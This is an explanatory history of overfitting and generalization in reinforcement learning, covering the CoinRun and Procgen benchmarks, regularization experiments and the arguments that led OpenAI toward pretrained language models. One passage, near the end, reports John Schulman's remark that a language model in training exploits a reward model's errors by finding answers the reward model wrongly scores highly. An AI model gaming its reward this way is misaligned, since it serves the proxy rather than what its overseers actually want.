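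A player who gets 5,000 attempts at a level does better to recognize it and recall what comes next than to learn to react to obstacles in general. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compared this to speed-running, in which people memorize a level to finish it as fast as possible. A CoinRun agent might identify a level by its background, or by a feature no other level in the set has, such as two enemies before the first platform. Bertran and colleagues proved that a policy that uses such clues can get more reward on the training levels than one that plays by the general rules of the game. Training therefore rewards the agent for overfitting. The general policy becomes the better choice only with a larger set of levels or some interference with training.

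OpenAI's researchers preferred to train agents on a fixed set of levels and test them on new ones. The unlimited supply of levels also makes it possible to compare how fast agents learn when every level is new. No agent can overfit under those conditions, and IMPALA-CNN learned much faster than Nature-CNN there too. But well-chosen training settings can make an agent learn faster without making it generalize better, and only the fixed set would reveal that.

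### Remedies tested on 500 levels

The researchers used 500 levels as the standard training set for testing remedies for overfitting, because agents trained on so few levels overfitted badly. Most of the remedies were forms of regularization, which means changing the training so that a network does better on new data, often with a lower training score. Regularization is routine in supervised learning, but RL researchers had seldom used it, presumably because it appears to bring no benefit when an agent is tested on its training levels. The researchers tried each remedy on IMPALA-CNN, with three runs for each setting.

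Dropout helped, but less than L2 regularization. It switches off a random selection of the network's units during training, so that the network cannot rely on a few of them. Switching off 10 percent worked best. L2 regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimizes, the loss:

total loss = PPO's loss + w × (sum of the squared weights)

Each update then shrinks every weight a little, and a weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it up. The best value of w was 0.0001.

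Image augmentation and batch normalization also brought clear improvements. To augment the images, the researchers covered parts of each one with rectangles of random sizes and colours, so the agent could not depend on any one detail. Batch normalization rescales each layer's output using the average and spread of the current batch. The average and spread vary from batch to batch, and the resulting noise seems to be part of why the method helps networks generalize.

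Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour helped most. The researchers either had the game sometimes replace the agent's chosen action with a random one, or raised PPO's entropy bonus, a term that favours policies which spread their probability over several actions. The two methods worked about equally well. The comparison with L2 regularization is not quite even, because agents with added randomness or dropout learned more slowly and trained for 512 million timesteps instead of 256 million. But extra time alone would probably not have helped, because the agent with no remedy began to overfit after about 200 million timesteps, and stopping there would have slightly improved its test score.

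This result and the maze experiments of Zhang and colleagues suggest that randomness reduces overfitting without preventing it, by an amount that depends on the game. In the maze experiments, sticky actions and random starting positions produced small gains on unseen mazes, but agents still memorized random rewards despite sticky actions. OpenAI's researchers expected randomness to matter less in games that are already unpredictable.

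An agent trained with augmentation, batch normalization and L2 regularization did only slightly better than an agent trained with one of them, so the researchers suspected that all three address much the same weakness. They had little success combining randomness with the other methods and could not explain why.

In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) retested some of these combinations on the same 500 levels. They gave every agent L2 regularization and augmentation, and added one further method to each. Dropout lowered the test score, and batch normalization lowered it most. The two basic methods alone therefore beat OpenAI's best combination, which included batch normalization.

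Igl and colleagues suggested that this happens because an RL agent produces its own training data by playing, whereas in supervised learning the data don't depend on the network. Noise inside the network can make the agent hit an obstacle, which ends the episode before the agent has seen the rest of the level. The noise also disturbs PPO's comparison of an action's old and new probabilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because random actions also make the agent hit obstacles, yet OpenAI had found them the most effective remedy. Still, it shows that a method's value in supervised learning is a poor guide to its value in RL.

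OpenAI invited other researchers to train on the same 500 levels and compare their test scores directly. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues published code with one command for training on those levels and another for choosing a different 500. The code tests agents only on levels of the highest difficulty, as in the first version of the paper, and Igl and colleagues tested their agents the same way. These scores are not comparable with those in the table above, because harder levels lower the test score and widen the gap.

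OpenAI no longer maintains the code, but researchers still use a later version of the game. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each to see whether a network's weights indicate how well it will generalize. Each agent trained for only 150,000 timesteps and then played 500 unseen levels.

### Platforms and mazes

To find out whether CoinRun was unusual, OpenAI's researchers also counted how many levels an agent needs in two other games they had made. Both games require the agent to remember where it has been, so the researchers added to IMPALA-CNN an LSTM, which carries information from one timestep to the next.

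In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered across a larger level, and the agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps while avoiding monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns another 9. The agents trained for 2 billion timesteps, eight times as long as in CoinRun.

| Training levels | Average return in training | Average return in the test |
|---|---|---|
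| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

When trained on 100 levels, the agent scored more than six times as high on those levels as on new ones. The gap had almost disappeared at 6,400 training levels, but adding more raised the test score by another 40 percent, so a small gap does not show that an agent has trained on enough levels.

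The training score fell at first, as expected when there is more to memorize, but rose again as the set of levels grew further. This rise is odd because a larger training set usually worsens the training score in supervised learning. The researchers attributed it to the range of difficulty among the levels. With more levels to learn from, an agent is more likely to pick up skills on easy ones that help it with hard ones. The agents had also not finished learning. With an unlimited supply of levels and about 6 billion timesteps of training, the average return levelled off at 20.

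Overfitting was worse in RandomMazes than in CoinRun, although the game looks much simpler. The agent has 500 timesteps to find the goal in a square maze 3 to 25 cells wide, and it sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it. Training lasted 256 million timesteps, as in CoinRun. With 1,000 training mazes, the agent reached the goal in 92.1 percent of training episodes and 68.1 percent of test episodes. With 16,000 mazes, which had been more than enough levels for IMPALA-CNN in CoinRun, the rates were 99.2 percent in training and still only 87.5 percent in the test. The gap fell below one percentage point at 64,000 mazes and vanished at 128,000.

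IMPALA-CNN had reached a gap of less than one point in CoinRun with 8,000 levels. The mazes are visually much simpler but required about eight times as many levels, which may be because they require memory. The researchers wondered whether an LSTM was the right kind of memory for the task, since it could learn to solve almost every maze but needed so many examples.

In *Stack more levels* (2026), researchers trained PPO agents with three styles of play on between 100 and 50,000 levels of a Mario game and tested them on 1,000 new ones. The agent that concentrated on running won 9.1 percent of the new levels after training on 100, 46.2 percent after 1,000, 63.0 percent after 10,000 and 64.8 percent after 50,000. A coin-collecting agent improved from 20.2 percent with 100 levels to 85.5 percent with 50,000. An agent that attacked enemies reached 82.3 percent with 10,000 levels but only 68.0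 percent with 50,000. Total training time was the same for every set, so this agent had less practice on each level when there were 50,000, and the researchers suspect that its riskier style needed more. Adding levels may therefore hurt an agent by reducing its practice on each one, so none of these counts should be treated as a fixed property of a game.

### Mazes, Atari modes and arcade games at other laboratories

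In 2018, several other groups published tests of agents on unseen levels or game modes, using different algorithms and games. They all found that agents trained on a few levels fail on others, so the CoinRun result is probably not peculiar to PPO.

Zhang and colleagues, at Google, used the A3C algorithm, and their agents could see the whole maze. In the simplest mazes, which were empty rooms of 9 by 9 squares, 1,000 training levels were almost enough to close the gap. RandomMazes took more than sixty times as many. Their harder mazes, with walls that form tunnels, also required more levels than the empty rooms. One agent trained on ten tunnel mazes picked up a nearby object in a new one, then stayed in the same corner, repeatedly walking into walls until the episode timed out.

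Zhang and colleagues' comparison of networks supports what OpenAI found with Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN. After training on 100 of the simplest mazes, fully connected networks, which have no built-in structure for images, scored an average of 0.9 on unseen mazes out of a possible 2.1. Ordinary image-processing networks scored 1.2 and larger ones 1.4, though all three kinds had perfect training scores. The larger image-processing networks were also better than the ordinary ones at memorizing mazes with random rewards, so a greater capacity to memorize did not make them generalize worse. Zhang and colleagues think the match between network and task matters more. An image-processing network treats an object the same way wherever it appears, which suits these mazes because an object's value doesn't depend on its position.

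Farebrother and colleagues, who tested DQN on unfamiliar modes of Atari games, had few levels to work with, since a game has fewer than ten modes on average. In Freeway, the agent's score in some other modes rose and then fell as it kept refining its play in the standard mode, which is the classic sign of overfitting. In Hero, the agent could play from the first level to the third or fourth. In a mode that starts at the fifth level, which adds very little that is new, it scored 82 points, compared with 1,425 for an agent trained from scratch in that mode.

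Farebrother and colleagues also tried dropout and L2 regularization together. In the Freeway mode where vehicles change speed, the zero-shot score rose from 15.8 to 20.6, still well below that of an agent trained there from scratch. In a Breakout mode that hides the bricks, the score fell from 43.4 to 31.0. The benefit was clearer when the agent kept training in the new mode. After 50 million frames of fine-tuning in the harder Hero mode, an agent first trained with regularization averaged 4,105 points, while one first trained without it averaged 497. Results varied considerably between runs, but they suggest that a zero-shot test can understate how much an agent has learned that is useful elsewhere.

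Six months before CoinRun, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) came closest to OpenAI's approach in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*. They wrote level generators for four arcade-style games that each also have five human-designed levels. In their version of Zelda, where the player must find a key and leave through a door, an agent trained on one human-designed level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level but did worse than random play on three of the other four. An agent trained on four human-designed levels scored between 6.95 and 8.17 on those levels and 1.91 on the fifth.

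Justesen and colleagues then gave agents a newly generated level in every episode. Some agents always played at maximum difficulty. Others started with the easiest levels, which became slightly harder after each win and slightly easier after each loss. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents trained only at maximum difficulty never won a hard level, while those trained with adjustable difficulty won 57 percent of them. CoinRun's fixed mixture of easy and hard levels serves a similar purpose. OpenAI's researchers noted that adjusting the difficulty to the agent would have made training more efficient, but they kept the fixed mixture for simplicity.

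### One generator for training and testing

The same program generates CoinRun's training and test levels. An agent that closes the gap between its training and test scores has therefore shown only that it can handle other levels the program might produce. Those levels all have the same kinds of obstacles, the same three difficulty settings and a coin at the far right. The test doesn't measure how well the agent would handle a hand-designed level, let alone another game.

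Justesen and colleagues tested this step by training agents on generated levels and then trying them on the human-designed ones. The table below gives the results as percentages of the maximum score, for whichever training method did better on hard generated levels.

| Game | New generated levels, maximum difficulty | Five human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Zelda | 66 | 11 to 47 |
| Solarfox | 63 | 45 to 76 |
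| Frogs | 57 | 0 on all five |
| Boulderdash | 28 | 10 to 20 |

Solarfox was the only game in which the agents did about as well on the human-designed levels as on the generated ones. In Frogs, they won more than half of the hard generated levels but never won any of the five human-designed levels. One of the five begins with a river in the player's first row, which the generator never produces. The other four are not so unusual, and the researchers could not fully explain why the agents failed on them. They describe the problem as overfitting at a higher level, to the generator itself. An unlimited supply of levels does not prevent this, because every level the generator produces has the same omissions.

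Kirk and colleagues raise a related objection to benchmarks that rely entirely on generated levels. Because a seed changes everything about a level at once, a researcher can see that an agent fails on a new level but can't easily tell whether a longer gap, a different background or an unfamiliar order of obstacles caused it. They recommend combining random generation with features that researchers can vary one at a time, which would also allow tests on values outside the training range.

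An agent can complete every CoinRun level by running right and avoiding obstacles, whether or not it has learned that the coin is the goal. Later experiments moved the coin and found agents that ignored it and kept running. In the original test, those agents would have scored as well as any others. CoinRun was also a single game with two companion games, so it did not show how typical its level counts were. OpenAI's next benchmark, Procgen, included CoinRun as one of sixteen games.

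## Procgen, December 2019: the same test across sixteen games

OpenAI released Procgen Benchmark on 3 December 2019, explaining that CoinRun alone was probably "not fully representative" of the challenges RL agents face. The suite has sixteen games, including CoinRun, each with its own level generator. OpenAI wanted it to combine the variety of games in the Atari collection with the variety of levels in CoinRun.

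OpenAI had also considered large commercial games. Dota and StarCraft each offer plenty of variety, but experiments on them are slow, and using more than one game is even harder. Procgen's games run at thousands of timesteps per second on a single processor core. By its release, Procgen had become the standard research platform of OpenAI's RL team.

### The games and the rules for using them

Most of the games resemble old arcade titles. Miner and Leaper draw directly on level generators that Justesen and colleagues had written for Boulderdash and Frogs. The last two columns of the table give the limits the benchmark uses to put scores from its hard setting on a common scale.

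| Game | What the agent has to do | R_min | R_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | Eat smaller fish and avoid larger ones until it outgrows them all | 0 | 40 |
| BossFight | Dodge a large starship's fire and shoot back when its shields drop | 0.5 | 13 |
| CaveFlyer | Steer a ship through caves to a friendly ship | 2 | 13.4 |
| Chaser | Collect every orb in a maze while enemies give chase | 0.5 | 14.2 |
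| Climber | Climb platforms and collect stars | 1 | 12.6 |
| CoinRun | Run and jump to a coin at the far right | 5 | 10 |
| Dodgeball | Hit every enemy with a ball without touching a wall | 1.5 | 19 |
| FruitBot | Pass through gaps in walls, taking fruit and leaving other objects | −0.5 | 27.2 |
| Heist | Find keys, open coloured locks and steal a gem | 2 | 10 |
| Jumper | Find a carrot in an open world, with a compass | 1 | 10 |
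| Leaper | Cross busy roads and a river | 1.5 | 10 |
| Maze | Find the cheese in a maze | 4 | 10 |
| Miner | Dig out diamonds under falling boulders, then reach the exit | 1.5 | 20 |
| Ninja | Jump between ledges and clear bombs with throwing stars | 2 | 10 |
| Plunder | Sink enemy ships and spare friendly ones before time runs out | 3 | 30 |
| StarPilot | Dodge and shoot enemies in a scrolling shooter | 1.5 | 35 |

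As in CoinRun, a seed determines everything about a level, including its layout, its pictures and background, and where and when things appear. In BossFight, it also sets the enemy's health and the order of its attacks. Nothing random happens once a level has begun, so the same actions in the same level always have the same result. An agent could therefore memorize levels perfectly, limited only by how many there are.

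Every game shows the agent a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and offers the same fifteen actions, so researchers can use one training program for all of them. Some actions do nothing in some games. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tried all fifteen from identical positions in eight of the games. The number of actions with distinct effects ranged from 4 in FruitBot to 11 in StarPilot.

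Cobbe and colleagues designed the games to need little or no memory, and the agent normally sees only the current image. They also made CoinRun considerably harder by removing the two small squares that showed agents in the original version how fast they were moving. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

Each game has a hard and an easy setting, which use different mixtures of levels, though difficulty still varies widely within each. On the hard setting, the standard test of generalization uses 500 training levels and 200 million timesteps of PPO, which takes about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or about 384 processor-hours for a single run of all sixteen games. The easy setting uses 200 training levels and 25 million timesteps, and needs roughly an eighth of the computation. The results below are from the hard setting unless otherwise noted.

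### A common scale for sixteen games

A return of 8 is good in CoinRun and poor in Plunder. To average across the suite, Cobbe and colleagues convert each raw return R into a normalized return:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

In CoinRun, the coin is worth 10 points, so an agent that reaches it in 80 percent of levels has a raw return of 8. With R_min at 5 and R_max at 10, its normalized return is (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6.

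The lower limit is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. In CoinRun, such an agent still collects the coin in about half of all levels, presumably by always running right and jumping. Subtracting this score removes what an agent can earn without looking, and makes some respectable results look much worse. In the 2018 experiments, the Nature-CNN agent trained on 100 levels completed 66.8 percent of new levels. If a blind agent would have completed half of the new levels, the Nature-CNN agent's normalized return was only about 0.34.

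For eleven of the games, the upper limit is the highest possible score. For CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, Cobbe and colleagues generated many levels and averaged the highest possible score in each. StarPilot and FruitBot have no obvious practical maximum, so their limit is the score PPO reached after 8 billion timesteps, forty times the standard training length. The result for the whole suite is the mean of the sixteen normalized returns.

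A score of zero on this scale is usually better than random play. On the easy setting, Keshari found that an agent pressing buttons at random scored below R_min in most of the eight games tested. In CoinRun it earned 3.28 on unseen levels, a normalized return of −0.34, so for an agent that can't see the screen, always pressing right is evidently better than pressing buttons at random.

### From 100 levels to 100,000

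For the main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. Every agent trained for 200 million timesteps with PPO and the IMPALA-CNN network, and they repeated each run four times. They then tested the agents zero-shot on levels drawn from the full range the generator can produce.

In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to the small training sets. OpenAI summed up the results with two figures that are easy to confuse:

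- All the games required training on 500 to 1,000 levels before agents could generalize to new ones, according to OpenAI's announcement.
- Some games required as many as 10,000 levels before the gap between training and test scores closed.

The lower figure is roughly where test scores start to improve noticeably. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels for the standard test because it is near that region, where a better algorithm can show the largest effect. An agent trained on 500 or 1,000 levels may still do far worse on new levels than on its training levels. The higher figure is the top of a range, and other games needed fewer levels. Both figures were read from curves without an exact criterion, and both depend on the network and the length of training, as the CoinRun results had already shown.

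The word "all" in the announcement also seems too strong. In BossFight, training and test scores stayed between about 8 and 12 out of a possible 13 at every size of training set. Even agents trained on 100 levels must have learned a good deal about fighting bosses they had not met. The bosses' attacks come from a limited set, so there may be less to learn than in a maze or a platform level.

With 500 training levels, agents overfitted badly in most of the sixteen games. They were also far from mastering the levels they had trained on, where their average normalized return was below 0.6. In some games, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels was small only because the agents played badly on both. In Keshari's results, for example, agents trained for 8 million timesteps on 200 easy CoinRun levels scored 5.74 on those levels and 5.72 on new ones, while an agent that cannot see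 the screen scores about 5.

Keshari also trained agents on three games for 25 million timesteps, the standard length for the easy setting. The raw returns below, from agents trained on 200 levels, show why a gap between training and test returns is hard to interpret without knowing what random play would earn.

| Game | Random play, new levels | Trained agent, training levels | Trained agent, new levels |
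|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 29.98 | 27.87 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 26.88 | 20.96 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 6.94 | 3.00 |

FruitBot has the largest gap in raw points, but its agents clearly learned to play new levels. In Heist, the only reward is 10 points for stealing the gem. The trained agents stole it in 69 percent of their 200 training levels and 30 percent of new ones. Random play succeeded in 32 percent, so nearly everything the agents had learned helped only on the levels they had trained on. Keshari's training settings differed somewhat from OpenAI's, but Keshari read OpenAI's own graph as showing an even lower final score on new easy Heist levels, near 2.

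The method of choosing actions also affects these scores. A researcher can either draw each action at random according to the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, after 8 million timesteps, Keshari's agents averaged 5.93 on new levels with the first method and 0.60 with the second. Random play earned 1.17. When one action is only slightly more probable than the others, an agent that always takes it may repeat the same useless move indefinitely. OpenAI's code draws actions at random, as did all ten other research programs in which Keshari found a test on new levels.

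### Why more levels raised the training score

In many Procgen games, as in CoinRun-Platforms, training scores rose once the training set passed a certain size, contrary to the usual pattern in supervised learning. Total practice was fixed, so an agent with 100 levels got 2 million timesteps on each, while one with 100,000 levels got 2,000. The second agent still often scored higher on its training levels.

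Cobbe and colleagues again attribute the rise to the mixture of levels, which they call an implicit curriculum. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks ordered from easy to difficult. A large random set of Procgen levels contains many easy ones, which the agent can learn from first even though nobody has arranged the levels in order.

This only works if skills carry over from one level to another, which would explain why the effect has a threshold. As long as the agent memorizes each level separately, additional levels only give it more to memorize. Once it begins to generalize within the training set, practice on any level improves its play on the rest. Supervised learning has no close equivalent, because a network that classifies photographs receives the right answer for every example, however difficult, while an RL agent that never reaches the coin receives no information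 about how to reach it.

A further experiment supports part of this explanation. For each of eight games, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist, the researchers picked one difficult level in which random play almost never finds a reward, and trained PPO on that level alone for 200 million timesteps. The average return was zero in all eight. PPO can therefore fail completely on a single level of a game that it learns when trained on a varied set of levels.

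The levels were chosen for their difficulty, though, and the paper gives no scores on them for agents that had trained on many other levels. A more direct test would have been to remove the easy levels from a large training set and see whether the benefit disappeared, but Cobbe and colleagues did not do this. Their explanation fits the evidence well, particularly since Justesen and colleagues had found that agents trained only on the hardest Frogs levels never won one, but variety could also help in other ways.

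In many games, training on more levels improved both training and test scores, so a researcher who can generate levels does not have to sacrifice training performance to do better on the test. The difficulty arises when levels are scarce, as they were in Sonic.

### A fixed sequence of levels

An Atari game presents its levels in a fixed order, and the player reaches later levels only by completing the earlier ones. To find out how this affects learning, Cobbe and colleagues arranged Procgen's levels the same way, using the easy setting. Each episode began on the same first level, the agent moved to the next level when it completed one, and any failure ended the episode. For the test, they kept these rules but drew the levels at random.

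In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels and their training scores kept rising, but they did badly on random sequences of levels. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the game in general, and called the training scores an "illusion of meaningful progress". Most Atari researchers looked only at training scores, so they would have seen only steady improvement.

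The small number of levels explains much of this. Cobbe and colleagues write that agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game, so most had even fewer levels to learn from than the smallest training set in the main experiment. In Heist they averaged fewer than four levels in a row. CoinRun appears to be an exception, since its training scores on the published graph run into the hundreds, which at 10 points a coin means dozens of levels. Practice was also uneven, because the agent replayed the first level in every episode and reached later ones only after completing all the earlier ones.

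The scoring does exaggerate the contrast. Since one failure ends the episode, an agent that completes each level with probability p will complete, on average,

p / (1 − p)

levels in a row. At 95 percent that is 19 levels, at 75 percent it is three, and at 50 percent it is one. An agent that completes three quarters of new CoinRun levels would thus average about 30 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero on a graph that extends to more than a thousand. "Almost nothing" may be too harsh for some of the games. It is still a fair warning about the Atari method, because the training score gave no hint of how large the difference would be.

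### Larger networks, and PPO against Rainbow

In the CoinRun experiments, a larger network had generalized better, even though it could memorize more. Cobbe and colleagues tested whether this held across the suite. They trained versions of IMPALA-CNN with 1, 2 and 4 times the original number of channels in every layer, as well as the smaller Nature-CNN. A channel is one of the filtered versions of the image that a layer computes. They estimated that quadrupling the channels gives a network about sixteen times as many weights.

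The researchers measured how fast each network learned with an unlimited supply of levels and how well it played new levels after training on 500. Larger networks did substantially better on both measures, though the improvement was much greater in some games than in others. Nature-CNN "almost completely" failed to train.

That failure is striking because Nature-CNN had completed about 90 percent of levels in the original CoinRun when trained on enough of them. Procgen's levels vary more in appearance, and the agents no longer had their speed shown in the corner of the image, so the small network may have had too much to represent. Because Nature-CNN also differs from IMPALA-CNN in depth and design, its failure is weaker evidence about the effect of size alone than the comparison between the three versions of IMPALA-CNN, which have the same structure. The researchers reduced the learning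 rate for the wider versions and looked for other settings that might favour one network, but found no obvious gains.

This implies that some of what looked like a weakness of RL in 2018 and 2019 was due to small networks. By Keshari's count, a standard IMPALA-CNN for Procgen has only about 622,000 weights. Cobbe and colleagues tested at most four times as many channels, so it is unknown from their results how far the improvement would have continued.

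Cobbe and colleagues also compared two algorithms, PPO and Rainbow, with mixed results. Rainbow hardly learned anything in Procgen with its usual settings. The researchers suspected that such varied levels made its weight updates too erratic, and they got much better results when they ran eight copies of the program and averaged their updates. PPO was still much more consistent across the sixteen games, but Rainbow did significantly better in several of them. The researchers could not explain Rainbow's low scores in the others.

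One possible cause is Rainbow's lower discount factor (0.99, compared with 0.999 for PPO), which gives less weight to distant rewards, because games such as Jumper and Maze give no reward until the agent reaches the goal. Both algorithms were trained and tested on the unlimited supply of levels, so the comparison measured how fast they learn and cannot show which one overfits more.

The order was reversed in the Sonic benchmark, where Rainbow trained from scratch scored nearly twice as much as PPO. Procgen's results make it hard to call either algorithm better in general. They also make it unlikely that OpenAI's PPO was simply set up badly, since the same implementation, with settings tuned for Procgen, achieved competitive scores on Atari.

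### One agent for each game

Procgen's standard tests train a separate agent for each of the sixteen games. OpenAI's training program takes the name of one game and a number of levels, and produces an agent for that game. A score for the whole suite is an average over the sixteen agents. The standard tests therefore don't measure whether one agent can learn all sixteen games, or whether an agent trained on fifteen can play the sixteenth. Kirk and colleagues accordingly treat each Procgen game as a separate generalization problem.

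The suite therefore did not test whether an agent could apply its experience to unfamiliar games, the goal OpenAI had announced with Universe. It did show that overfitting to levels is common across many games, which CoinRun alone could not show. It remained unknown how much training on StarPilot would help an agent in BossFight, where it also flies a ship and dodges fire. That experiment would have been easy to set up because the games share the same image size and actions.

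Other researchers later used the games in this way. In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) said earlier Procgen research had studied generalization to new levels "rather than fundamentally new tasks". They trained a single network to imitate expert agents, using recordings of them playing twelve of the games. To test it on the other four, they showed it a few expert playthroughs of a level and then had it play that level, without changing its weights. It did better the more playthroughs it saw, and it beat networks trained to imitate one playthrough at a time.

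This is some evidence of transfer between games, but the network had a lot of help. In Plunder, it did about as well as a lookup table that copies the expert's action whenever the screen matches a recorded one. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) split the games into the same groups of twelve and four, used a network that could look up relevant past experience, and reported negative results on Procgen.

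Procgen may be a comparatively easy benchmark, even as a test of new levels. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) ranks it as the easiest of the benchmarks in its experiments, because the agent's body and the objects it interacts with stay the same and only colours and layouts vary. The only Procgen game in those experiments was CoinRun, which fits that description better than BossFight, whose generator also changes how the enemy behaves.

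## What the results implied for generalist agents, and their part in OpenAI's turn to language models, 2018–2021

OpenAI's researchers treated overfitting as a problem that better RL algorithms could solve. Their results can also serve as evidence against the whole plan of building a generalist agent by RL. Researchers have made the points in that argument separately, and together they run as follows:

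1. A generally intelligent agent must carry its skill over to situations it has not met.
2. Agents that learned by RL from scratch often needed thousands of levels of one simple game before they could play other levels of the same game equally well.
3. People have to build every environment and write its reward.
4. Useful tasks rarely come as an environment with a reward attached.
5. Text offers an enormous variety of situations that people have already written down.

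If all this is true, RL from scratch is a poor route to general intelligence, and pretraining on text is a better start. Pretraining means training a network on a large body of data before it learns any particular task. A language model does this by predicting the next word or part of a word in text, mostly from the internet.

The benchmarks are evidence only for the level counts in premise 2, but those counts multiply the work in premise 3. If an agent could learn a game from ten levels, and then learn a new game from its experience of ten others, a small team could build all the games and levels the agent needed.

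### New situations and the number of levels

A general agent has to cope with new situations. DeepMind (2021) named the lack of this ability as a limit of RL's best-known successes, including its own. AlphaZero, its program for board games, had to train from scratch for each game. The agents that mastered Atari games, StarCraft II and Dota 2 had the same limitation.

The premise leaves open how much practice the agent may have in a new situation. In 2016 OpenAI wanted an agent that would master unfamiliar games quickly, which allows for some practice, but the CoinRun and Procgen tests allowed none. Tests without practice can miss learning that shows only after fine-tuning, as Farebrother and colleagues found with the Atari game Hero. The Sonic benchmark allowed practice, but its results were not encouraging either, since Rainbow did nearly as well from scratch as the best agent with joint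 training.

Defenders of RL have several answers to the number of levels agents needed. In CoinRun and the maze game, agents trained on enough levels did as well on new levels as on old ones, so nothing in RL itself prevents a network from learning the general rules of a game. Ten thousand examples is also a small number by the standards of supervised learning. ImageNet, a collection of photographs on which researchers trained many image classifiers, has more than a million labelled pictures. And once someone has written a level generator, making the ten-thousandth level takes no more work than making the first.

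Another reason for caution is that anyone comparing reinforcement learning with language models in 2021 was also comparing very small networks with a very large one. The standard Procgen network has about 622,000 weights. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion, about 280,000 times as many. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* predicted that "much larger networks" would generalize better, as they commonly do in supervised learning, although its experiments showed diminishing returns at the largest size tested.

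These replies are strong for new levels, but a generalist agent has to handle new games. If it needed to train on as many games to play a new game as Procgen agents needed levels to play a new level, the thousand or so games in Gym Retro would be at the point where generalization begins, well short of the 10,000 levels that some Procgen games required. This is only an analogy. Games differ from each other more than levels of one game do, which would raise the number, but some skills, such as tracking a moving object, might be useful in hundreds of games and lower it.

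By 2021, researchers had hardly tested generalization between different games. OpenAI released the full version of Gym Retro partly to study generalization "between games with similar concepts but different appearances", but it does not appear to have published a large experiment of that kind. In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game. They also remarked that generalization is more plausible when training and test tasks share the same physics and mechanics, which unrelated games do not.

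The nearest thing to a result comes from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and a co-author of all three benchmarks. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of his interviews, reports his later view of Universe, OpenAI's 2016 platform. He said that OpenAI built many environments and trained jointly on all of them to get a general agent, but the system was unwieldy and the models did not generalize. He still thought the idea was correct, though perhaps a decade too early. In a 2018 post that Schulman co-wrote to launch the Retro Contest, OpenAI had blamed only Universe's software, which was slow and unreliable. The two accounts are compatible, but together they make Universe weak evidence about RL, because an agent trained on faulty environments may fail to generalize for reasons unrelated to its algorithm.

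### Building environments and rewards

Building Procgen took the kind of labour described in premise 3. For each of its sixteen games, someone had to design the rules, the reward and a generator whose levels an agent could nearly always complete. OpenAI ended its announcement of Procgen by inviting people who wanted to help "develop diverse environments" to apply for a job. It had earlier hoped the public would help with this work. According to XinReality's wiki article *OpenAI Universe*, the company promised tools that would let anyone add environments to Universe, but never released them.

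In a competitive game, an agent can play against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and people have less to design. TeamDay reports that Schulman remains fond of such games for this reason. In July 2021, DeepMind went further with a system that generated a vast number of different games, so that people no longer had to design each one. By then, designing environments by hand was becoming less necessary for simple game worlds, but it was still necessary for training agents to do most work that people would pay for.

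Premise 4 concerns that kind of work, and Schulman has explained the difficulty most clearly. He told the podcast TalkRL in 2022 that in RL benchmarks "you usually just code up the reward function", but that outside a simulator people have to look at what the system did and decide whether it was good. This is slow. His example was WebGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2021 to look things up on the web and write answers with citations. Raters compared two answers at a time, and according to a fuller transcript of the interview on Hugging Face, he said that one comparison might take half an hour and that the team ended up using only the final verdict.

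Nobody could train a game agent this way, because people could not judge enough episodes. The CoinRun agent with an unlimited supply of levels played about 2 million episodes. At half an hour each, one person would need about 114 years of nonstop work to judge them all. OpenAI trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the raters' preferences, and then used it to score the language model's answers. This method, RL from human feedback, also depends on pretraining. An agent that starts from random weights has to change almost completely, but Schulman said that he and his colleagues could make fairly small updates because the pretrained models did not need to change much.

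So the lack of a ready-made reward is a serious objection to RL from scratch, but a weaker one to RL in general. This objection is also separate from overfitting, since an agent that could master CoinRun from ten levels would still need someone to tell it what counts as a good answer to a question about history. The reward model can also generalize poorly, because it is itself a network trained on limited data. Schulman pointed out that a language model in training will find answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. He considered this worse than ordinary failure on unfamiliar data, because training pushes the language model toward the reward model's errors.

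OpenAI's attempts to use the web as an environment allow a rough comparison of agents before and after pretraining. In World of Bits, an early project, an agent had to carry out instructions on websites, such as finding the address of a building, by looking at the pixels on the screen. Schulman told TalkRL that this was "way too early" and that OpenAI dropped it for several years. WebGPT revived the idea with a pretrained model, and it worked. But WebGPT also had an easier task, because it read the text of web pages instead of pixels and used a short list of commands, such as searching, scrolling and quoting.

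### Text as a source of variety

In October 2021, Eric Jang, who worked on robot learning at Google, published the essay *Just Ask for Generalization*, which makes the most detailed case for learning from existing data. It starts from the claim that large amounts of diverse data matter more to generalization than clever design. If so, how well a system generalizes depends on how fast one can push diverse data into a large enough network. Jang calls networks trained by supervised learning "excellent data sponges" and argues that RL absorbs data much less efficiently.

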